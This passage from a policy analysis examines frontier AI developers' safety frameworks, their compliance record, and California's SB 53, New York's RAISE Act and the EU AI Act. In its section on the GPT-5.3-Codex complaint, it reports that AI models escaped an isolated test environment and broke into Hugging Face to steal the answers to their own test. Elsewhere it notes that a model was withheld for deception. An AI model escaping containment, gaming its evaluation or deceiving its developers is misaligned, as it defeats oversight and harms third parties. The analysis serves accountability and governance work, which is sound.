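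A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Companies have a fair reason to keep some security measures private, and except for the commitment on public reporting, the pledge did not require them to publish proof. The scores can also overstate compliance. Several companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models covered by the promise. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

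The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future pledges require companies to report, perhaps six months later, what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

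Some of the most specific evidence on compliance comes from a company's review of itself. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending it. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold scaling-up of the model.

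Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk. That seems plausible for a delay of three days. The missing safety margin is more serious, because it was meant to stop a model from passing a dangerous threshold between tests. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence, and it changed the policy to reflect this. It also doubled the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush them. Both changes are defensible, but each made a requirement that the company had missed easier to meet. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

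### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can read a company's protocol and the safety report that comes with a new model, but they generally cannot see models the company uses only internally, the raw test results, the security around the weights or the discussions before a release. They have therefore seldom been able to allege a specific breach. One exception is a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, made under California law.

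Some independent reviewers get more access to companies, on terms the companies have to accept. METR has done much of this work. It relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The terms of outside reviews vary a good deal. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several developers, the companies could not veto the final publication, but any of them could leave without announcement before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a company missing from the report left or never took part.

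In October 2026 METR published a review of the conclusions about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. A reviewer in that position can find bad arguments but will have trouble finding facts the company left out.

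### How the protocols have changed

Even perfect compliance would mean little if a company could rewrite a requirement whenever it became inconvenient. Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, which makes its policy the easiest to follow over time. The main changes up to May 2026 were these:

| Version | Effective from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | A commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level of capability |
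| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically faster AI progress |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | A wider exemption for attacks by insiders in one of the security standards |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A complete rewrite, with published safety goals and regular Risk Reports |
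| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI-accelerated research, and a statement that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

A further version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Some revisions have weakened the company's commitments and others have strengthened them. The security standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 extended that exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Version 3.2 gave people outside management some control. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewer.

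Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed its most important promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 moved the more demanding measures into industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic also presented the new version as more transparent and accountable, because the company would have to publish its goals and risk assessments. After readers asked for clarification, version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not replace a promise to pause, since every company already has that freedom.

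An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The writer expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people but argued that the old ones had never been as hard as they looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

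This is a fair reading of the old text, but only a partial defence. A company that wants to abandon a written promise has to announce and explain the change, and the embarrassment may deter it. That deterrent disappears once the promise is removed. The same post concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself. Lawmakers may have thought so too, since GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

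OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often. The 2023 beta version allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version replaced that scale with the High and Critical thresholds, dropped persuasion as a tracked category and added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. That version was still in force when OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, and the promised rewrite will be the first major revision since April 2025.

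The case for such a clause is that a company does little good by keeping expensive safeguards on its own model if users can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival is careless. If every leading developer adopted the same rule, the others would only have to be somewhat more protective than the least careful one with a comparable model. The commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic both made in Seoul contain no exception for what competitors do, so it is doubtful that a protocol with such a clause fully keeps them.

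### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A 2026 dispute over one threshold in Anthropic's policy, for AI that speeds up AI research, shows how these problems combine. If models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last and leave less time for safety checks. By the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

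The February 2026 text placed the threshold at the point where AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This could mean either that AI doubled the rate at which models improved or that it doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate at which models improved. Under that definition, a company whose researchers work twice as fast could remain below the threshold, because they may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, which would keep progress from doubling.

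Anthropic had trouble with this judgement even before the rewrite. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold in the older policy, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly.

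In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people judge AI's effects on their work badly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

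The next Risk Report followed in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

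A company whose best estimate is just under two can truthfully say it has not yet crossed the threshold. But a reader of the public report would not have known how close the company was or how unsure it was, and a safety threshold exists largely to convey that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as NDTV reported.

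METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about eleven weeks, its researchers examined test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. Their main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

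The clearest public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI itself. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. METR used "well-specified" to mean tasks that software can grade, and it cautioned that models may be improving more slowly at messier work.

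Whether these figures put Anthropic over its threshold depends on how one reads the policy. METR's best guess, according to 80,000 Hours, was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If progress runs at 1.9 times its former rate, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.7 times, which is less than double. But METR compared today's pace with that of 2024 and 2025, while the baseline in Anthropic's February text is 2018–2024. If progress was slower in the earlier years, today's pace would be more than twice that rate. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher describing her colleagues' work, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

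Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and did so. It could not publish the redacted evidence, so readers have to trust its judgement on what caused the speed-up and what the likely bottlenecks are.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions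 but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get the report. He thought that Congress should demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary. If Congress kept the report confidential, this would address McCandlish's concern about competitors better than publication would.

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic relied on an expected speed-up, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This makes the August statement harder to assess. A company whose central estimate was just below two and whose research was still accelerating might well have expected to pass two soon. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think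 otherwise in August, but the public evidence does not show what they were.

Anthropic deserves credit for much of this. It invited METR in, gave it data that almost no outsider had seen and let it publish a conclusion less favourable than the company's own. Nobody could have forced it to do any of this under the policy before April. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold, clarified its meaning, chose what the public could read and decided when to declare the threshold reached. The outside review made these decisions visible but left them all with the company.

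### Releases that companies held back

Companies have also accepted commercial costs for the sake of safety. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the preview of Mythos only to selected organisations, although it could have sold it widely. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers and later abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also held back the wide release of GPT-5.6, but it did so at the government's request, so the delay is weak evidence that the company follows its own protocol.

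Some of the voluntary decisions also don't show that a protocol works. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception, which is not one of the three risk categories in the Preparedness Framework. The company seems to have used its own judgement to do more than its thresholds required. That is reassuring about the people who made the decision, but different leaders could have released the model without crossing any of those thresholds.

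OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is a closer test, because its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards existed. Smaller-scale training continued, and OpenAI restarted its large run four days before it published the Critical finding. If the new safeguards were already adequate when the large run restarted, OpenAI did roughly what it had promised, but only OpenAI knows how well they worked at that point.

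## State laws that make developers publish and follow their own frameworks

When OpenAI resumed its large training run in August 2026, no federal law required it to convince anyone that its new safeguards were adequate. California has begun to regulate such decisions. Under SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, the largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, the state's term for a safety protocol, and the attorney general can seek a fine from a company that does not follow its own framework. The law was the first in any US state aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

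In the act's opening findings, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The act makes the practice compulsory but leaves most of the frameworks' content to the companies.

### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

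The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that its developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

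Only large developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face for ignoring these duties.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information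 that people could find elsewhere in much the same form and falls in a company's share price.

### What the law fixes and what it leaves to the company

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects: the outside standards it uses, its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its review of those thresholds and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risks of using its own models internally.

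The attorney general could therefore object to a framework that skips one of these subjects. The attorney general would find it much harder to argue that a threshold is too high, since the act requires only that the company define one.

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The framework must explain how the company defines and tests them | How high they are and which tests count |
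| Safeguards | The framework must explain how they follow from test results | Which safeguards to use and whether any result stops development |
| Outside assessment | The framework must describe the company's approach | How much to use outsiders, and what they may see |
| Changes | Yearly review, and publication of any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | What to change, and when |
| Release | A public report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | Whether to release it |
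| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments for the state, by default every three months | A different schedule, if it is reasonable |

A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change. It could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain why a month later. No official could refuse the change. Even so, a company can no longer revise its framework without disclosing it, which the earlier voluntary arrangements did not rule out.

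### Statements, secrets and incidents

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. This defence does not apply to breaches of the framework itself.

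Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

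The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to the office. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

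California allows developers to follow certain federal incident-reporting standards instead of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard breaks California law if it fails to do so. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become legally binding on companies that opt in. The provision does not cover the framework requirement, so a developer could not meet that requirement by signing a federal accord.

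### Employees and penalties

The act gives California no power to inspect a developer's offices or models, so employees may be the state's best source of information. The act protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. They may make these disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager.

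Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must send monthly updates to those who do. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

An analysis from the California Legislature lists two late changes that weakened enforcement. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although outside testers may be as well placed as employees to notice a breach. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

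### The duty that SB 1047 would have imposed

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to design a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

SB 1047 also required companies to write their own protocols, but it held those protocols to a standard the companies did not set. Under the final text, a developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed such a risk. A developer that fully followed a weak protocol could still have broken the law. The bill also called for yearly outside audits. An April 2024 draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024),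 would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications, but later amendments dropped the division.

No court has decided what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model, so under SB 1047 a developer could not have known in advance whether its safeguards were enough. Under SB 53, a company can check its conduct against its own published framework. The reason Newsom gave for objecting to SB 1047 was different: a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

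### New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

New York's RAISE Act lost some of its strongest provisions in the same way. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the June 2025 version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill as introduced also required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, contains neither provision and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

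New York's final act largely follows California's model. Large developers write and publish their own frameworks, and several key definitions match, including the one for models that deceive their developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 24-hour deadline as California's for reporting imminent danger. Developers have 72 hours to report other critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

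The more important difference may be the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, with authority to make rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and fund the office through a levy, neither of which California requires. The department may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

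New York will have an office with permanent staff who can respond to what companies publish, while California depends on its attorney general to bring a case. The New York office might require developers to disclose facts that outsiders now have to guess, but it has no duty to approve a framework before a company uses it. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and higher for repeated ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028.

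South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the government. The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as its first to reach High capability in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution, writing in *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

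The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had then skipped safeguards that its framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for protections against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

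OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

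Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because one of its earlier, less capable models had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

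To win a case, the attorney general would have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex is a frontier model, which depends on how much compute OpenAI used to train it, and that the disputed sentence belongs to the framework that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow. A court would also have to reject OpenAI's reading of that sentence and find that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's good faith would help it against a charge of misleading the public, particularly since its safety report set out the narrower reading. The act offers no good-faith defence to a charge of breaching the framework, so the court would have to decide what the framework meant.

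OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework before the release. It could then have released the model without the extra safeguards and published its reasons for the change within 30 days. This would have made the public no safer, but SB 53 penalises a company for departing from its framework as written, so a company that amends the framework first is unlikely to be penalised.

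In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no penalty over the model since. Autonomy became an issue again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and broken in to steal the answers to their own cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked independently for days.

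Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could no longer rely on its narrower reading, because the newer models seem to have met both conditions, though this does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy five months earlier. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the newer models had also reached the Critical threshold, and said that it was conducting a review with outside advisers. The attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November on two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

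### What a $1 million fine can deter

A company must have a framework only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation equals about 0.2% of annual revenue, or roughly 17.5 hours of revenue.

A more useful comparison is with what a company gains by releasing a model early. Let *g* be the extra money that the model brings in each day, and *T* the number of days that a missing safeguard would have delayed it. Let *p* be the chance that the state proves its case, *n* the number of violations, and *F* the fine for each. A company that cares only about money will release early if

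g × T > p × n × F.

If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, *g* is about $137,000 a day for a company at the $500 million floor. Even if the company is certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation, releasing early is profitable when the safeguard would take more than about seven days to install. If the state has only a one-in-five chance of proving its case, the break-even point falls to about a day and a half.

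For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same 10% is worth about $5.5 million a day. If a fine were certain, the company would recover it in less than five hours. With the original $10 million maximum, that would have taken a little under two days.

These figures overstate the gain because they use revenue rather than profit, and some customers would wait for a delayed model. Others might switch permanently to a rival, which would make a delay more expensive. Neither adjustment changes the result much for the larger company.

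The number of violations could matter more than the maximum fine for each. SB 53 does not say what counts as a single violation, so a court might count one for each release, each missing safeguard or each day. If it counted days, a company at the revenue floor would face fines of up to $1 million a day for a daily gain of $137,000. That would deter the company if it thought the state had more than about a 14% chance of winning. The $20 billion company would gain more than it paid in fines even if it were certain to lose.

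Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death or other serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. These penalties would have applied mostly after harm occurred, while SB 53 allows a fine when a company breaks its framework, even if nobody is hurt.

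Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit can expose a developer's internal emails, and a finding that the developer broke its own safety rules could put off business customers, investors and recruits. For the largest developers, the main deterrent is probably these other consequences. These consequences depend on people learning of the breach, so the act's reports and whistleblower protections matter more than its penalty clause.

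### Complying by promising little

Johnston described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and avoid violating it. This describes the framework requirement accurately but leaves out the law's incident reporting requirements and employee protections.

The law may discourage strong promises. Before 2026, companies faced no legal penalty for breaking a commitment, whether it was precise or vague. Now a company can be fined if it promises to halt development at a certain test score and then continues, so promising only "appropriate" measures is much less risky.

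Several passages in OpenAI's Governance Framework, which it wrote for California and the European Union, would be hard to breach. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, including independent evaluators, and that it tailors its safeguards to each model "as appropriate". It describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. The framework also has a firmer rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

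Some of this caution is reasonable. Nobody knows how best to measure a model's ability to evade human control, and a company that set a number now might soon find it was the wrong one. Publication also puts some pressure on companies, because researchers can compare frameworks and customers can ask why one is weaker than another. The low grades that protocols received before the law took effect suggest this pressure is limited.

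### Powerful models below the threshold

SB 53's duties also depend on a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which may no longer identify the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some had fallen far below the threshold.

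McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said that if AI takes over more of the research on those algorithms, models may improve even faster without much larger training runs.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the figure as the compute used in a single training run. California adds the compute from later modifications to that of the original run, so a few of these models might still exceed the threshold. McCandlish evidently thought many did not, since he expected a lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation.

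Anthropic presumably still counts as a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But its framework has to cover only its frontier models. For its other models, SB 53 doesn't require a public report at release or incident reports, and the company could depart from its framework without being fined. The whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, so it also protects employees of a covered developer who report a danger from a model below the threshold.

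McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Lowering the threshold might not have been enough to cover it. Nobody died or was injured, so the break-in would probably have counted as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers who want such events reported would also have to change that definition.

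*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer examination, and updating the threshold as the technology changed. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that laws based on the size of the initial training run would weaken as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting compute used for reinforcement learning. It does not count the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, and no count of operations can reflect improvements in algorithms.

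Anthropic called the 10^26 compute threshold a starting point when it endorsed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has urged lawmakers to lower it to 10^25. McCandlish thought this would affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believed its training was more efficient. The change would help for a while, but if developers each year needed a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability, the tenfold cut would be out of date in about two years. A lower threshold would also cover more low-risk models, although the $500 million revenue floor would still exempt small companies from writing a framework.

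Lawmakers looking for a better measure could consider pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to pace their development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports work on shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss alone would therefore miss many of the abilities that make a model dangerous. Test results would measure those abilities more directly, but a developer gets them only after training the model, and it may have designed the tests itself.

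Compute is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders usually can't, because companies keep the figures secret, and until December the public had no reliable way to tell which Claude models SB 53 covered. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, and it must consider whether people outside the company could verify them. The legislature would have to make any change to the compute threshold.

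### Why developers keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a document written for regulators and a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI models, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes the company's capability tiers, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents.

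Developers have practical reasons to keep their compliance documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. The laws have their own definitions of catastrophe and lists of subjects to cover, and one compliance document can satisfy several laws. OpenAI's compliance document covers models that meet the legal compute thresholds, whereas its Preparedness Framework applies regardless of compute. A company may also want to try an ambitious safeguard before it risks a fine for failing to deliver it.

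The division also affects who controls the text. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the Governance Framework needs and oversees the changes. A board committee oversees material changes, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days, as California requires. Lawyers have good reason to remove any promise the statute does not require.

As a result, the voluntary policy can be bolder but has less legal force. In her February report on GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. In July she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. OpenAI's choice of the Governance Framework as its statutory document supports the later description. The Governance Framework also has no specific rule on misalignment safeguards for models with High cyber capability, so a complaint like the one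 in February would now have a much weaker basis.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", once models become more capable or competition intensifies. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and stopped promising to take the most demanding measures on its own. It made the change openly and gave its reasons, and nothing suggests that SB 53 prompted it. But the law could not have prevented the change, because the promise was in that voluntary policy. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

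SB 53 still applies in part to the voluntary policies, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models. If OpenAI claimed to have applied a safeguard from the Preparedness Framework and knew that it had not, the attorney general could seek a fine. But OpenAI would not violate the act by truthfully announcing that it would no longer apply the safeguard. A legislature could close this gap by treating every safety commitment a developer publishes as part of its statutory framework, but companies might respond by publishing fewer commitments.

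## The European Union's law and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets a developer's main safety duty directly. A company that offers one of the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce the severe risks the model creates, whatever its own safety protocol contains. A company that faithfully follows a weak protocol can therefore still break European law, although California could not fine it under SB 53 for the protocol's weakness.

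The Act states this duty in very general terms. A Code of Practice sets out measures for meeting it, and each company that signs the Code writes its own framework for carrying them out. The company sends that framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.

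### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than this amount of training suggests, but the Commission decides.

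The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can amend the threshold too, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new law. Some of the 2026 Claude models that fell below California's threshold probably exceed the European one, and the Commission could designate others if they are as capable as the leading models.

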